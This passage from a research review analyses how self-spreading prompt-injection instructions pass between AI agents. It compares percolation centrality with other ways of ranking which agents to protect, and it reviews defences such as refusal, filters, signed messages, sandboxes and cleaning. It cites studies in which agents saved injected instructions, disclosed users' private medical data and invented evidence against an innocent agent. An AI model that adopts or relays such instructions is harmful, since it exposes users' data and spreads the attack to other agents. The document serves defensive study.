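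The advantage of protecting the top-ranked channels disappeared when attackers could work out which channels were protected. In a test on three simple layouts, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. Always protecting the top two held attack success to 9.2% against an attacker who used the same ranking. Against one who avoided the protected channels, attack success was 58.3%, slightly worse than the 55.0% for protecting two channels at random. Choosing two at random from the top four did better, at 47.8%. A defender who uses any fixed ranking, including percolation centrality, could have the same problem.

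The most damaging channels were often the hardest to reach. In one layout, attacks on channels from internal agents succeeded about 70% of the time, but an attacker would need to compromise one of those agents or intercept its messages. Channels that carry customer messages or database records are easier to reach, and attacks on them succeeded 5–18% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore rank only the channels an attacker can reach. In percolation centrality, basing infection scores on likely entry points would also account for an attacker's access.

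### Why hubs matter so much in some experiments

Moving an attacker to the hub nearly tripled its success in one experiment, while graph features were almost useless in another. The results differ partly because an attacker at the hub controls every message the hub sends, whereas Li and colleagues corrupt one channel at a time.

In a star, the graph features can therefore hardly help. The customer-service star has four leaves and eight channels, and every channel has the hub at one end. Each channel lies on four shortest paths, and none has another route around it. Channels into the hub differ from channels out of it in the number of links at each end, but the scoring method averages out these differences. If all eight channels are in use, the graph score ranks them equally. The same is true of a one-way ring, so in two of the five layouts used for the ranking test, choosing by graph features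 alone is no better than choosing at random.

The experiments also measure harm differently. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, an attack does more harm if it converts more agents. In the customer-service system, harm depends only on the final decision, so a false database record that reaches the supervisor can cause all of it without spreading further. The agents in the discussion experiment also have the same task and information, so position is the main difference between them, whereas the customer-service agents have different information, which the graph doesn't show.

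Despite their differences, both experiments show that an agent with only one source of information is easy to mislead. Leaves in a star receive messages only from the hub, so no other agent contradicts an attacker there. Among the customer-service layouts, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where agents can compare several messages. Li and colleagues include this effect in their ranking by treating a channel as less risky when the agents at its ends have many links. One would expect the opposite from the hub studies, but this rule reflects how easily the receiver can check a message rather than how many agents the sender can reach.

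It is much less clear that extra sources protect against an instruction that copies itself. In the document experiment, a single infected document was usually enough, and also reading several clean ones would not necessarily cancel it out, so more links could mean more chances of exposure. The persuasion results therefore don't show that a densely connected network is safe from prompt injection. In both settings, though, an agent with many readers can expose many others, as the largest spreaders did in the document experiment.

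A count of readers or links explains the naming-game medians and the exchange of confident answers, and can also be used to identify the largest spreaders of infected documents. None of these experiments shows that shortest paths predict spread better than such counts. Percolation centrality would have to improve on them to be worth the extra work.

### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would compare each agent's percolation centrality with how far the harmful instructions spread when a defender protects that agent. Researchers could start a simulation like those in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, pause it when a few assistants were infected, and score the remaining assistants using only the messages and infections recorded so far. Including later messages would give the measure information that a defender would not yet have.

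They would then resume the same simulation many times, making a different assistant immune each time, and see how many others became infected. If percolation centrality works, immunising the assistants with the highest scores should prevent the most infections. They should compare percolation centrality with betweenness, number of readers and distance from the nearest infected assistant.

GPT-5.6 Luna would be a better choice for this experiment than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because a model that lets the instruction reach nearly every assistant would make all the rankings look equally bad. The network should include some agents that have few readers but connect separate groups. Otherwise, counting readers would probably rank agents in much the same order as a path-based measure. Agents should also get similar numbers of turns, so that an agent doesn't look important just because it acts more often.

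Such a test should be affordable. Making each of 30 assistants immune in turn, with 20 runs for each, would take 600 runs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports 4,002 small simulations run while developing the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $198.58 in calls to that model, or about five cents each. The 30-agent simulations are roughly ten times as large, so 600 of them might cost about $300 for each starting point. Covering several networks, models and stages of an outbreak would multiply that cost, but the total would still be small for a research project.

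## Agents that refuse, filter or rewrite messages

A harmful instruction can stop at an agent for several reasons, and the reason determines which other agents are protected. An agent that refuses an instruction, for instance, protects itself but leaves the message for the next agent to read.

### Six ways to interrupt the spread

An interruption can act in four ways. It can reduce the share of exposed agents that become infected, or the share of infected agents' writing that contains the instruction. It can also remove the message, document or memory that holds the instruction, or restore an infected agent to normal.

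| What happens | Effect on the spread | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An agent refuses the instruction | Lowers that agent's uptake | The message, which other agents may read |
| A filter or an agent deletes the instruction | Removes the carrier, so later readers aren't exposed | Copies elsewhere |
| A summary leaves the instruction out | Lowers onward transmission | The original text, and possibly an infected writer |
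| A label shows where a message came from | Lowers uptake, if readers act on the label | The instruction itself |
| An agent warns others | Lowers uptake among agents that read the warning | Agents that are already infected |
| Someone cleans an infected agent | Restores the agent | The weakness that let the infection in |

An agent sanitises a message by deleting an instruction or leaving it out of a summary. Labels, warnings and cleaning affect the agents without changing the message's wording.

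### Refusal

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how often agents running one of five language models became infected. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a personal agent running continuously. In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect a clean one, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. The researchers then checked whether the clean agent had saved the instruction in its configuration file, whether it carried out the harmful action after a restart, and whether it passed the instruction on when it next handled an ordinary message.

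| Model | Saved it | Carried it out | Passed it on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The paper mainly reports the rate for all three steps together, but the rate of passing the instruction on is closer to the uptake probability q. The two rates differ most for Kimi-K2.5, which often blocked the harmful command but still sent the instruction to other agents. When the researchers restricted the commands that agents could run, harmful actions fell to zero, but agents still passed the instruction on in 70% of trials, down from 76%. A defender who checks only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

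The last column shows that an agent that refuses once sometimes complies on a later attempt. If attempts were independent, Kimi-K2.5's 22% would rise to 53% after three attempts, and GLM-5's 48% would rise to 86%. The actual figures were 40% and 56%, so an agent that refuses once is more likely than average to refuse again.

Refusal also depended on how the instruction arrived. GLM-5 became fully infected in 39% of trials when the instruction came in a direct message and in 90% when it came in a third-party add-on.

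*Mind Viruses* found large differences between models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the instruction in its configuration file. It deleted the instruction and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant. Microsoft found a similar gap in a simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections that worked on GPT-4o and two small open models. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the results are better evidence of how much models vary than of how current ones would behave.

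### Rules and warnings written into an agent's instructions

The easiest way to encourage refusal is to tell agents what to refuse. *Mind Viruses* tested this in a chain of short meetings, in which each newly infected agent then met clean agents. The researchers added one paragraph to the clean agents' configuration files, describing self-spreading instructions and telling agents not to comply. Four harmful or unwanted instructions stopped spreading, although they spread reliably without the paragraph.

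They then searched for versions that could get past the warning. Over 15 rounds they tried more than 150. None spread beyond the first agent it reached, and most didn't infect even that one. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but declined to pass the message on, the reverse of what Kimi-K2.5 did. This search used only Claude Haiku 4.5.

Written rules did much less in AgentWorm's tests. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of rules from advice that OpenClaw users share, and ran 60 trials with each set across four models. The rate of full infection was 65% without rules. General advice to be careful lowered it to 55%. A rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, one fewer full infection than with the general advice. Adding explicit protection for configuration files lowered it to 37%.

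Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the protective rule and the harmful instruction end up in the same file, where the model gives them equal authority. In *Mind Viruses*, however, the warning was also in a file that the agent could edit, so this can't fully explain the gap between the results. That warning was specifically about self-spreading instructions, and the models were different. Either difference could account for the gap, and no experiment has separated them. A short warning is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it would be a mistake to assume near-total protection on an untested model.

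### Filters between agents

A filter doesn't rely on the receiving agent's judgement. Paul and Nandy tested one at every agent boundary in their six-agent system, along with three other defences. They ran 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each, on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among the three.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinator's routing |
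|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filter at every boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor for unusual traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, down from 31.2%. The rates in the bottom row average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, but this wouldn't change the conclusion.

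The filter removed most instructions hidden in tool results but made no difference to those in messages between agents, although it checked both. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the filter looks for text that gives orders, and agents' messages to each other are full of legitimate orders, such as a coordinator assigning a task. Blocking all of them would stop the system working.

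In Paul and Nandy's tests, the filter worked best at the entrances to the system. The agents with the highest percolation centrality are relays, and much of what passes through a relay is messages between agents. A defender who uses these scores to decide where to put a filter may therefore put it where it works less well.

Some filters paraphrase whatever an agent retrieves, instead of blocking it, to try to remove hidden instructions. *PARSE* (2026) notes that this works well on standard tests, where injected text tends to have distinctive phrasing, but that it also rewrites the authoritative language of legitimate documents. A legal or medical agent may need that language unchanged.

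### Marking where a message came from

Labelling agents' messages goes back to early work on self-spreading instructions. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old, that an instruction could copy itself along a chain of agents. Success was about 20% lower when each agent saw only messages from its predecessors than when all agents shared the full history. In the restricted version, a single uninfected agent broke the chain, whereas with a shared history later agents could still read the instruction.

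They also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 agents met in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the infection reached all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in about 10.7. If each agent meets one other per turn, the number infected can at most double, so the minimum would be four turns for 10 agents and six for 50. The spread depended on the agents' memories, because each agent recalled only the three that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. In runs where the instruction couldn't raise its own importance score, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

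Lee and Tiwari propose LLM Tagging, a defence that adds a marker to everything an agent writes so that the next agent can tell it apart from the user's input. Neither tagging nor the existing defences they tried were enough alone, but combinations gave strong protection.

Later work has mostly confirmed that labels are not enough on their own. *PARSE* says that a related method, marking retrieved documents, adds no overhead and helps with obvious injections, but doesn't help the model recognise an instruction that reads like the rest of the document. Developers can also train models to give more weight to text marked as trusted. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk without eliminating it, and researchers have mainly tested it on models that weren't acting as agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) still cites tagging as an example of a defence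 designed for a whole agent system, and describes research on such defences as limited.

Paul and Nandy's system uses a stricter kind of label. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and the receiving agent quarantines anything unsigned. The language model doesn't have to decide whether to trust the label, which may be why the success rate of attacks sent through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%.

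But a signature shows who sent a message, not whether it is safe. If the system signs everything an agent writes, an infected agent's messages will have valid signatures. Signing should therefore work well against forged messages and less well against an instruction that real agents have adopted and are passing on. Paul and Nandy's tests don't separate the two cases, so the 2.8% may be too optimistic for the second.

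A label can also disappear when an agent rewrites a message. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an agent that received a short request to collect information about another agent's user. The agent wrote its own longer, friendlier request instead of forwarding the original, and the other agent answered with private medical details. Nothing in the new message identified the original sender. Rewriting can therefore make a harmful request more persuasive and harder to trace. A record of contributors, like the one in Paul and Nandy's system, would at least keep the request traceable.

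### Instructions that fade as they spread

Agents often reword the messages they pass on, and some of the meaning gets lost. *Mind Viruses* followed several ideologies through chains of ten meetings. Some messages survived mostly intact, but in some chains the original message faded until agents were spreading only a vague remnant, such as a promise to treat other agents as real. The infection rate didn't fall as the message faded. So rewording can make an instruction harmless without stopping it from spreading, and a defender who counts infected agents would miss the improvement.

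Zhang and colleagues, who followed chains for up to five hand-offs, also saw fading. When agents had to repeat the instruction themselves, chains lasted 3.0 hand-offs on average. The average was 4.1 when the instruction was in a web page and 4.8 when it was in an add-on, both of which agents share without rewriting. Summarizing can't weaken those copies, so someone has to take down the page or remove the add-on.

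An infected agent may also not try to pass the instruction on. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that had saved it in the file that loads at the start of every session infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they didn't try. Making the start-up file read-only therefore looks like an easy way to reduce onward transmission. Giving agents ordinary work also helped, because infected agents did their tasks instead of passing the instruction on.

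These effects may explain why researchers have found so little spread outside the laboratory. *Mind Viruses* searched an archive of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with posts up to 18 March 2026. Removing one spam campaign left about 700,000 posts. A keyword search reduced these to 35,000, and a language model classified about 2,000 of those, written by some 400 authors, as attempts to start something self-spreading.

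The search found no clear case in which an agent picked up an instruction from a post and then infected another agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the messages, and activity died out soon after they stopped. A mock religion for agents attracted more independent posts, but one agent still drove most of the traffic, and some of the interest may have come from humans. The search began with keywords for explicit attempts, so it could have missed subtler ones.

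### Agents that warn each other

Microsoft Research ran its tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting and sending messages for weeks. In one test on six agents, a single message reached all of them, and each disclosed private data and forwarded the message. It circulated for over twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. Such limits are a crude way to reduce onward transmission.

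A few agents on the platform took up protective habits without being asked. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although it had only been instructed to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded. Microsoft Research gives no before-and-after rates, so it's hard to say how much the warnings helped, but the repeated language shows that resistance can spread through the same channels as an infection.

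A warning given to one agent can even restore another that is already infected. In many of the *Mind Viruses* meetings, the agent with the protective paragraph persuaded the infected one to remove the instruction from its configuration file. This works only because an agent will rewrite its own configuration when another agent gives it a good enough reason, which is also how the infection spreads.

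### Cleaning infected agents

Infected agents seldom remove a harmful instruction on their own. Zhang and colleagues restarted them five times in each of 90 trials, and the instruction was still in the configuration file at the end of every trial.

They then projected what would happen if people cleaned agents from outside. The projection assumes uniform mixing: each of 40,000 agents has five contacts per cycle, and all agents are equally likely to meet and infect each other. In each cycle, a fraction γ of infected agents is cleaned and becomes susceptible again. If p is the chance of infection per contact and k the number of contacts, the share of agents infected settles at

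$$I^* = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+kp)}$$

When the measured rates for all three steps are used as p, cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle leaves 95–97% of the population infected, depending on the model. Cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle leaves 37–58% infected.

Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the infection dies out once the cleaning rate γ exceeds kp/(1 + kp), which is 67% for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. They conclude that frequent cleaning can't contain an outbreak, but a system that resets every agent between tasks would meet even these demanding targets.

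The results are also sensitive to p. Each trial allowed three attempts, which is generous for a single contact. With Kimi-K2.5's first-attempt rate of 22%, cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle would leave about 7% infected instead of 37%. But the rate for all three steps excludes agents that spread the instruction without acting on it. Setting p to 55%, the share that passed it on, would raise the proportion infected to 48%.

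Uniform mixing also removes the differences in network position that percolation centrality measures. The projection has no coordinators or team leads, so it can't show whether cleaning a well-placed agent first would help more than cleaning one at random.

Preventing the instruction from being saved worked better than cleaning up afterwards. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the system discards after each session. With the sandbox on, no infection lasted or spread. Zhang and colleagues found 50 real configurations on public websites, and none had the sandbox turned on.

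*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the original attackers and the agents they infect differently. Its detector, a neural network that takes the messages and the agent graph as input, estimates the chance that each agent is an attacker and the chance that it is infected. The detector also uses the constraint that an infected agent must have an attacker or another infected agent among its neighbours. The system replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of an agent that looks clean. It keeps a suspected infected agent in place and uses a language model to remove harmful content from its replies.

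An agent counts as "infected" here if it began with an acceptable answer and ended with a bad one after talking to others, which is a looser test than adopting an instruction that spreads. Across five kinds of test and two language models, an average of 43% of agents behaved badly after three rounds without a defence, compared with 10% with INFA-GUARD and 16% with the best earlier method, which looks only for attackers. In a separate comparison, dealing only with attackers and not with infected agents raised the attack success rate by 11% for attacks on memory and 30% for attacks through tools.

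Correcting an infected agent's replies immediately reduces onward transmission but doesn't remove the harmful instruction from the agent. Zhou and colleagues expect the agent to recover as it reads more good messages. That seems reasonable for a discussion lasting a few rounds, but not for an agent that has saved the instruction to a file. The detector also needs labelled examples for training and at least one round of conversation before it can identify infected agents.

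### How the defences fail

False alarms build up along a route. In the thirteen-agent example, information from a worker in one team reaches a worker in another after four hand-offs. If a filter at each hand-off wrongly stops 2.3% of harmless messages, the rate in Paul and Nandy's tests, about 9% of harmless messages on that route won't arrive.

Adding filters should make misses rarer, but only if the filters make different mistakes. Paul and Nandy's filter let through about 22% of the attacks in tool results that would otherwise have succeeded. Two filters with independent errors would let through about 5%, and three about 1%. Two copies of the same filter reading the same text would probably miss the same attacks, leaving the figure near 22%. Agents that share a language model have the same problem, since an attack that gets past one is likely to get past the others. Different models can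 also share a weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, four of the five models became fully infected in 87–91% of trials when the instruction came in an add-on.

Attackers can also change their approach after seeing what fails. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks, and they cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The search against the *Mind Viruses* warning is stronger evidence because it adapted, but it used only one search method and one model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* adds that studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so a defender shouldn't rank defences by comparing percentages from separate papers.

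Finally, an attacker can mislead the defence. *APEX* (2026) points out that some systems judge an agent's next action against a record of its past actions, and that the attacker may already have written into this record.

Warnings have the same weakness. On Microsoft Research's platform, an attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence, and an agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes. A defender who used those reports to set infection scores for percolation centrality would have protected the agents around an innocent one. In another test, agents that tried to verify a suspicious request unknowingly checked with accounts that the attacker controlled.

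A language model that filters messages is exposed to every harmful instruction it checks. If it only reads messages and raises alarms, like Paul and Nandy's traffic monitor, it can at worst miss an attack or raise a false alarm. If it rewrites messages, as in INFA-GUARD, other agents read its output, so it could pass those instructions on and belongs in the agent graph.

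## Whether source-weighted shortest paths fit agents that filter

A defender who protects the agent with the highest percolation centrality relies on an argument that Piraveenan and colleagues never set out in full. It has roughly five premises:

1. Harmful instructions travel by shortest paths.
2. Every agent on a path adopts the instruction and passes it on unchanged.
3. A path matters in proportion to how infected its source is, and nothing else about the path counts.
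4. Exposures act independently, so each infected message has the same chance of converting a reader whatever else that reader has seen.
5. The agent graph stays fixed while the instruction spreads.

The conclusion is that protecting the highest-ranked agent prevents the most infections. None of the premises is strictly true of AI agents, but the conclusion could still hold, because a defender only needs the top of the ranking to be right, and it can be right even when the assumptions behind the ranking are quite far off. A false premise matters only if realistic departures from it would lead the defender to protect the wrong agent.

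### Relays that differ in resistance

Treating all relays alike is reasonable if the agents run the same model with similar instructions. Their uptake probabilities should then be close, and the agents will often differ mainly in their position in the network.

If shortest paths ignore uptake probabilities, percolation centrality can give the same score to agents that filter very differently. In a network of four agents, B and C both read what A writes, and D reads what B and C write. A is infected. B filters well, with an uptake probability of 0.01, while C has an uptake probability of 0.9 and D adopts whatever reaches it. Two shortest paths lead from A to D, one through B and one through C. B and C therefore each get half the credit for reaching D, which is one of two possible targets, and both have a percolation centrality of 0.25.

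D escapes only if neither relay passes the instruction on, so its risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.901. The measure treats protecting B and protecting C as equally useful, although protecting C cuts that risk to 0.01 and protecting B cuts it only to 0.9.

Systems with the same layout do differ in this way. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in six multi-agent frameworks. Two of them, LangGraph and CrewAI, arranged four agents in a star, so percolation centrality would give them identical scores. Across the attacks, the false claim reached the final output in 99.7% of LangGraph runs and 42.2% of CrewAI runs. This compares whole systems, not two relays in one system, but it shows how much the graph can leave out.

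A defender of the measure can reply that resistance belongs in the graph, as the length of an edge. If the edge into each agent has length −ln q, where q is that agent's uptake probability, then the lengths along a route add up to −ln of the probability that the instruction gets all the way through. The shortest path is then the most probable one. In the diamond, the only shortest path to D now runs through C, so C scores 0.5 and B scores 0. (An agent that always adopts gives an edge of length zero, which NetworkX does not accept, so a tiny positive number has to stand in for it.)

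This is an easy improvement, and it ranks the diamond's two relays correctly. But the scores still don't reflect how likely the instruction is to get through. If C's uptake were 0.02 instead of 0.9, C would still score 0.5 and B would still score 0, although D's risk would be only 3% and neither relay would be worth much effort.

This scheme only partly captures rewording. An agent that rewrites an instruction into something harmless behaves like one with low uptake. But if an agent makes the instruction more persuasive, it raises the uptake of every agent that reads the new version, and a single q for each agent can't represent that.

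### Longer routes that carry more

When every agent has the same uptake probability, the shortest route is also the most probable single route, because each extra hand-off can fail. It is usually the fastest too. Durupinar (2026) found this pattern with alarm instead of instructions in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*. In one test, 26 simulated people, each controlled by a language model, stood along an 80-metre lane with four panicking agents at one end. The agents that became alarmed did so about one second later for each metre they stood from the panicking agents.

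When agents filter instructions, a longer route can be more likely to spread them than the shortest one. Suppose an infected agent A can reach T through F, or by a longer route through G and then H. F adopts the instructions with probability 0.05, G and H each adopt them with probability 0.9, and T always adopts them. The short route then succeeds 5% of the time and the long one 81% of the time.

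| Agent protected | Percolation centrality | Percolation centrality with −ln q lengths | Expected infections averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.333 | 0 | 0.06 |
| G | 0.333 | 0.667 | 2.48 |
| H | 0 | 0.333 | 1.58 |

The ordinary measure scores F and G equally and gives H a score of zero, because the shortest path to T doesn't pass through H. Yet protecting H prevents more than 25 times as many infections as protecting F. With the adjusted lengths, the measure ranks the three relays correctly.

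They work here because one route is much better than the other. Where several routes are about equally good, the adjusted measure counts only the best one, even if it is only slightly better. A random-walk version of percolation centrality would count all the routes, but on its own it doesn't account for filters. In the diamond, it gives relays B and C 0.375 each because they occupy the same position in the circuit.

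### What the source's infection score leaves out

Piraveenan and colleagues state that the weight of a path does not depend on the agents in the middle of it. This is defensible during an outbreak, when infection scores change from hour to hour but most other properties of the agents do not. A measure that responds only to the scores will still reflect the latest infections. Some properties of a source are also easy to include. If one infected agent writes twice as many messages as another, the defender can double its score, since only the scores' relative sizes matter.

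Percolation centrality weights shortest paths by their source, but other factors in the spread depend on the reader or the message. The measure also counts a path of four hand-offs as much as a path of two. In Durupinar's lane, 97% of the agents within 12 metres of the panicking group became alarmed at some point, but only 15% of those in the farthest band did. Percolation centrality would count relaying to either group in full.

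The immediate sender can matter too. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked small language models whether they accepted a claim about the next day's temperature, given how many of ten peers had accepted it. For a plausible claim, acceptance became more likely than not with three peers if the prompt described them as experts, but took 9.4 (an interpolated figure) if it described them as unreliable. An agent in a network receives an instruction from the last relay and may have no information about where it began. A trusted coordinator could therefore make an instruction from a weak source persuasive, and no score attached to the source can capture that effect.

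The content of the message may matter even more. Wu and colleagues gave new agents records of harmful work that had been cut short at different points. With one GLM model, the agent carried out the harmful action in 6 of 22 runs where the shortened record ended with a complete tool call, and in none of 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek's model acted harmfully in 85% of runs with the full record, but never with a shortened one. The researchers didn't vary the ending independently of the length, so the tool call may not fully explain the difference. Still, two messages from the same infected agent can clearly differ a lot in how infectious they are.

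These factors can be moved out of the infection score and into the edges by giving each pair of sender and reader an uptake probability for each kind of message. That is the right model, and the epidemic account by Wu and colleagues uses it. But it makes the source's score only one of several things that set the weight of a path, whereas percolation centrality assumes it is the only one.

### Repeated exposure

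The cascade model used for outbreak size treats exposures as independent, so if each infected message has a chance q of converting the reader, m messages convert it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. Percolation centrality is simpler still. It adds up paths one at a time, without accounting for whether two of them meet at the same reader.

Banerjee and Moghaddas recount Damon Centola and Michael Macy's 2007 argument that many behaviours spread differently from diseases. One contact can transmit a *simple contagion*, such as a disease or a piece of gossip, but a *complex contagion*, such as joining a risky protest, needs reinforcement from several contacts. According to *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), simple contagions benefit from links between distant regions, while complex ones need redundant links and wide bridges between groups.

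Shortest-path measures work poorly when agents must read an instruction from several others before adopting it, because these measures give their highest scores to agents on narrow bridges. Suppose two workers in the first team of the thirteen-agent network are infected, and an agent adopts the instruction only after reading it from two different agents. The team's lead becomes infected, but the outbreak ends there because the third worker reads only the lead and the coordinator has heard from only one infected lead. Percolation centrality still gives the coordinator 0.727, although protecting it would prevent no infections. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) argues that standard measures of distance and centrality generally approximate complex contagion poorly, because the agents' thresholds help determine which routes the contagion can take.

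Two studies from late 2026 measured how language models respond to several contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to decide whether to share political posts. They asked it 200 times for each combination of a post, the number of accounts an agent follows (k) and the number of those that had shared the post (m). This gave a response f(m, k), the chance of sharing at a single decision. An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so its total chance of having shared is

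$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(m',k)\bigr)$$

If f were a constant q, this would reduce to the formula for independent exposures, but f was far from constant. For every post, the chance of sharing rose from near zero when only a small fraction of contacts had shared it to near one when all had.

A fixed fraction of contacts did not trigger sharing either. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post had at most a 1% chance of sharing it, but one that saw 20 of 100 do so had a 20–94% chance, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the model shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. The same model can therefore produce something close to a simple contagion with one message and a complex contagion with another.

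These details changed the outcome for whole networks. Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents and compared predictions that used the full response with predictions that averaged over the number of contacts. On networks with large hubs, the averaged predictions missed the final share of agents reached by a mean of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. They also proved that the network's structure alone does not determine the size of this error.

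Banerjee and Moghaddas also found an S-shaped response. Their cascades were larger on clustered networks than on random ones with the same number of links (67% of agents against 43%), which is a mark of complex contagion. Their evidence is weaker because the populations had only 30 agents and the standard prompt came close to instructing the model to have a threshold, by telling each agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do.

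It is uncertain how far this applies to harmful instructions. In both experiments, an agent learns how many peers have endorsed something, which is unlike reading a document that contains a hidden instruction. In the shared-document experiment, most infected assistants adopted the instruction from the first infected document they read, so independent exposure looks like the better starting point for instructions that copy themselves. Thresholds seem more likely where agents vote, debate or look for agreement before they act.

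### Channels that open during an outbreak

Piraveenan and colleagues present the fixed graph as a feature. In their measure, nodes change state while the shortest paths stay the same, unlike in models of power failures, where each failure redirects the load. A fixed graph may be a good approximation for an outbreak that lasts minutes and spreads over channels the designers chose.

It fails if infected agents open new channels or if the defender's graph was already incomplete. Suppose D in the diamond can also read a file that A writes, and the defender doesn't know this. D becomes infected even if the defender protects C, which should cut D's risk from 0.901 to 0.01 based on the defender's graph.

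Wu and colleagues looked for hidden channels of this sort in public software for testing agents. Mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, can start each agent in its own container, an environment meant to keep runs separate. But the containers joined the same network by default, and the researchers passed three freshly generated markers between them using only the tools an agent would have. Switching off the receiver's network stopped the transfer. Another program, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and the same transfer failed there. The test does not show whether an agent would find the channel.

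Recalculating the scores as new messages appear in the logs solves part of the problem. But no centrality measure can score a channel that is missing from the graph, so a defender also has to test the boundaries directly, as Wu and colleagues did.

### Counting the infections averted

The counterexamples suggest a more direct measure. Instead of asking how many paths run through an agent, a defender can ask how many infections would not happen if that agent were immune. For agent v, the score is

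$$A(v) = \sum_{s \neq v} x_s \left( S_s - S_s^{(v)} \right)$$

Here S_s is the outbreak size when the infection starts at s, and S_s^(v) is the outbreak size after setting v's uptake probability to zero. As in percolation centrality, x_s is the infection score of the source.

In the diamond, protecting C averts 1.791 infections, 0.9 at C and 0.891 at D. Protecting D averts 0.901, and protecting B averts 0.011. B and C are no longer tied, and D now ranks second, although it relays to nobody and so has a percolation centrality of zero.

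The next table applies the score to the thirteen-agent network with one infected worker. When q = 0.5, for example, the coordinator would become infected with probability 0.25. The two leads behind it add 0.25 expected infections and the six workers behind it add 0.375, so protecting the coordinator averts 0.875 expected infections.

| Agent protected | Percolation centrality | Infections averted, q = 1 | Infections averted, q = 0.5 |
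|---|---|---|---|
| Infected worker's lead | 1 | 12 | 1.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.727 | 9 | 0.875 |
| Another lead | 0.273 | 4 | 0.3125 |
| Worker in the same team | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Worker in another team | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The relays rank in the same order as before, and the column for q = 1 shows why. Without each agent's own infection, the numbers in that column are 11, 8, 3, 0 and 0, and dividing them by 11 gives percolation centrality exactly. So with one source, one route to each agent and certain uptake, v's percolation centrality is the share of the other agents that a perfect filter on v's output would keep uninfected.

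Lower uptake reduces the number of infections that protecting each agent would avert, but it can't reverse the order of two agents on the same route. The instruction has to pass through the lead to reach the coordinator, so protecting the lead would avert every infection that protecting the coordinator would. This holds whatever each agent's uptake probability is, and it also holds in networks with loops, provided that one agent lies on every route to the other.

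There is no such guarantee for agents on different branches of a tree. A clean worker in the infected worker's team is two steps from the source, while another team's lead is three steps away. When q is below about 0.43, protecting the worker averts more infections than protecting the lead, although the worker's percolation centrality is 0 and the lead's is 0.273. In this example, q affects the ranking only below the top two places.

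Having several sources can change even the top of the ranking, because an agent may be upstream of another for one source and downstream of it for a different source. When one worker in each of two teams is infected, percolation centrality favours protecting the coordinator, but for this reason that is the better choice only if q is above about 0.74.

Alternative routes cause trouble for a different reason. Percolation centrality divides the credit for a target between the shortest paths, so each relay in the diamond gets half the credit for D. But if both relays always adopted the instruction, protecting only one would not protect D at all, because the other would still infect it.

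### Calculating it, and choosing several agents

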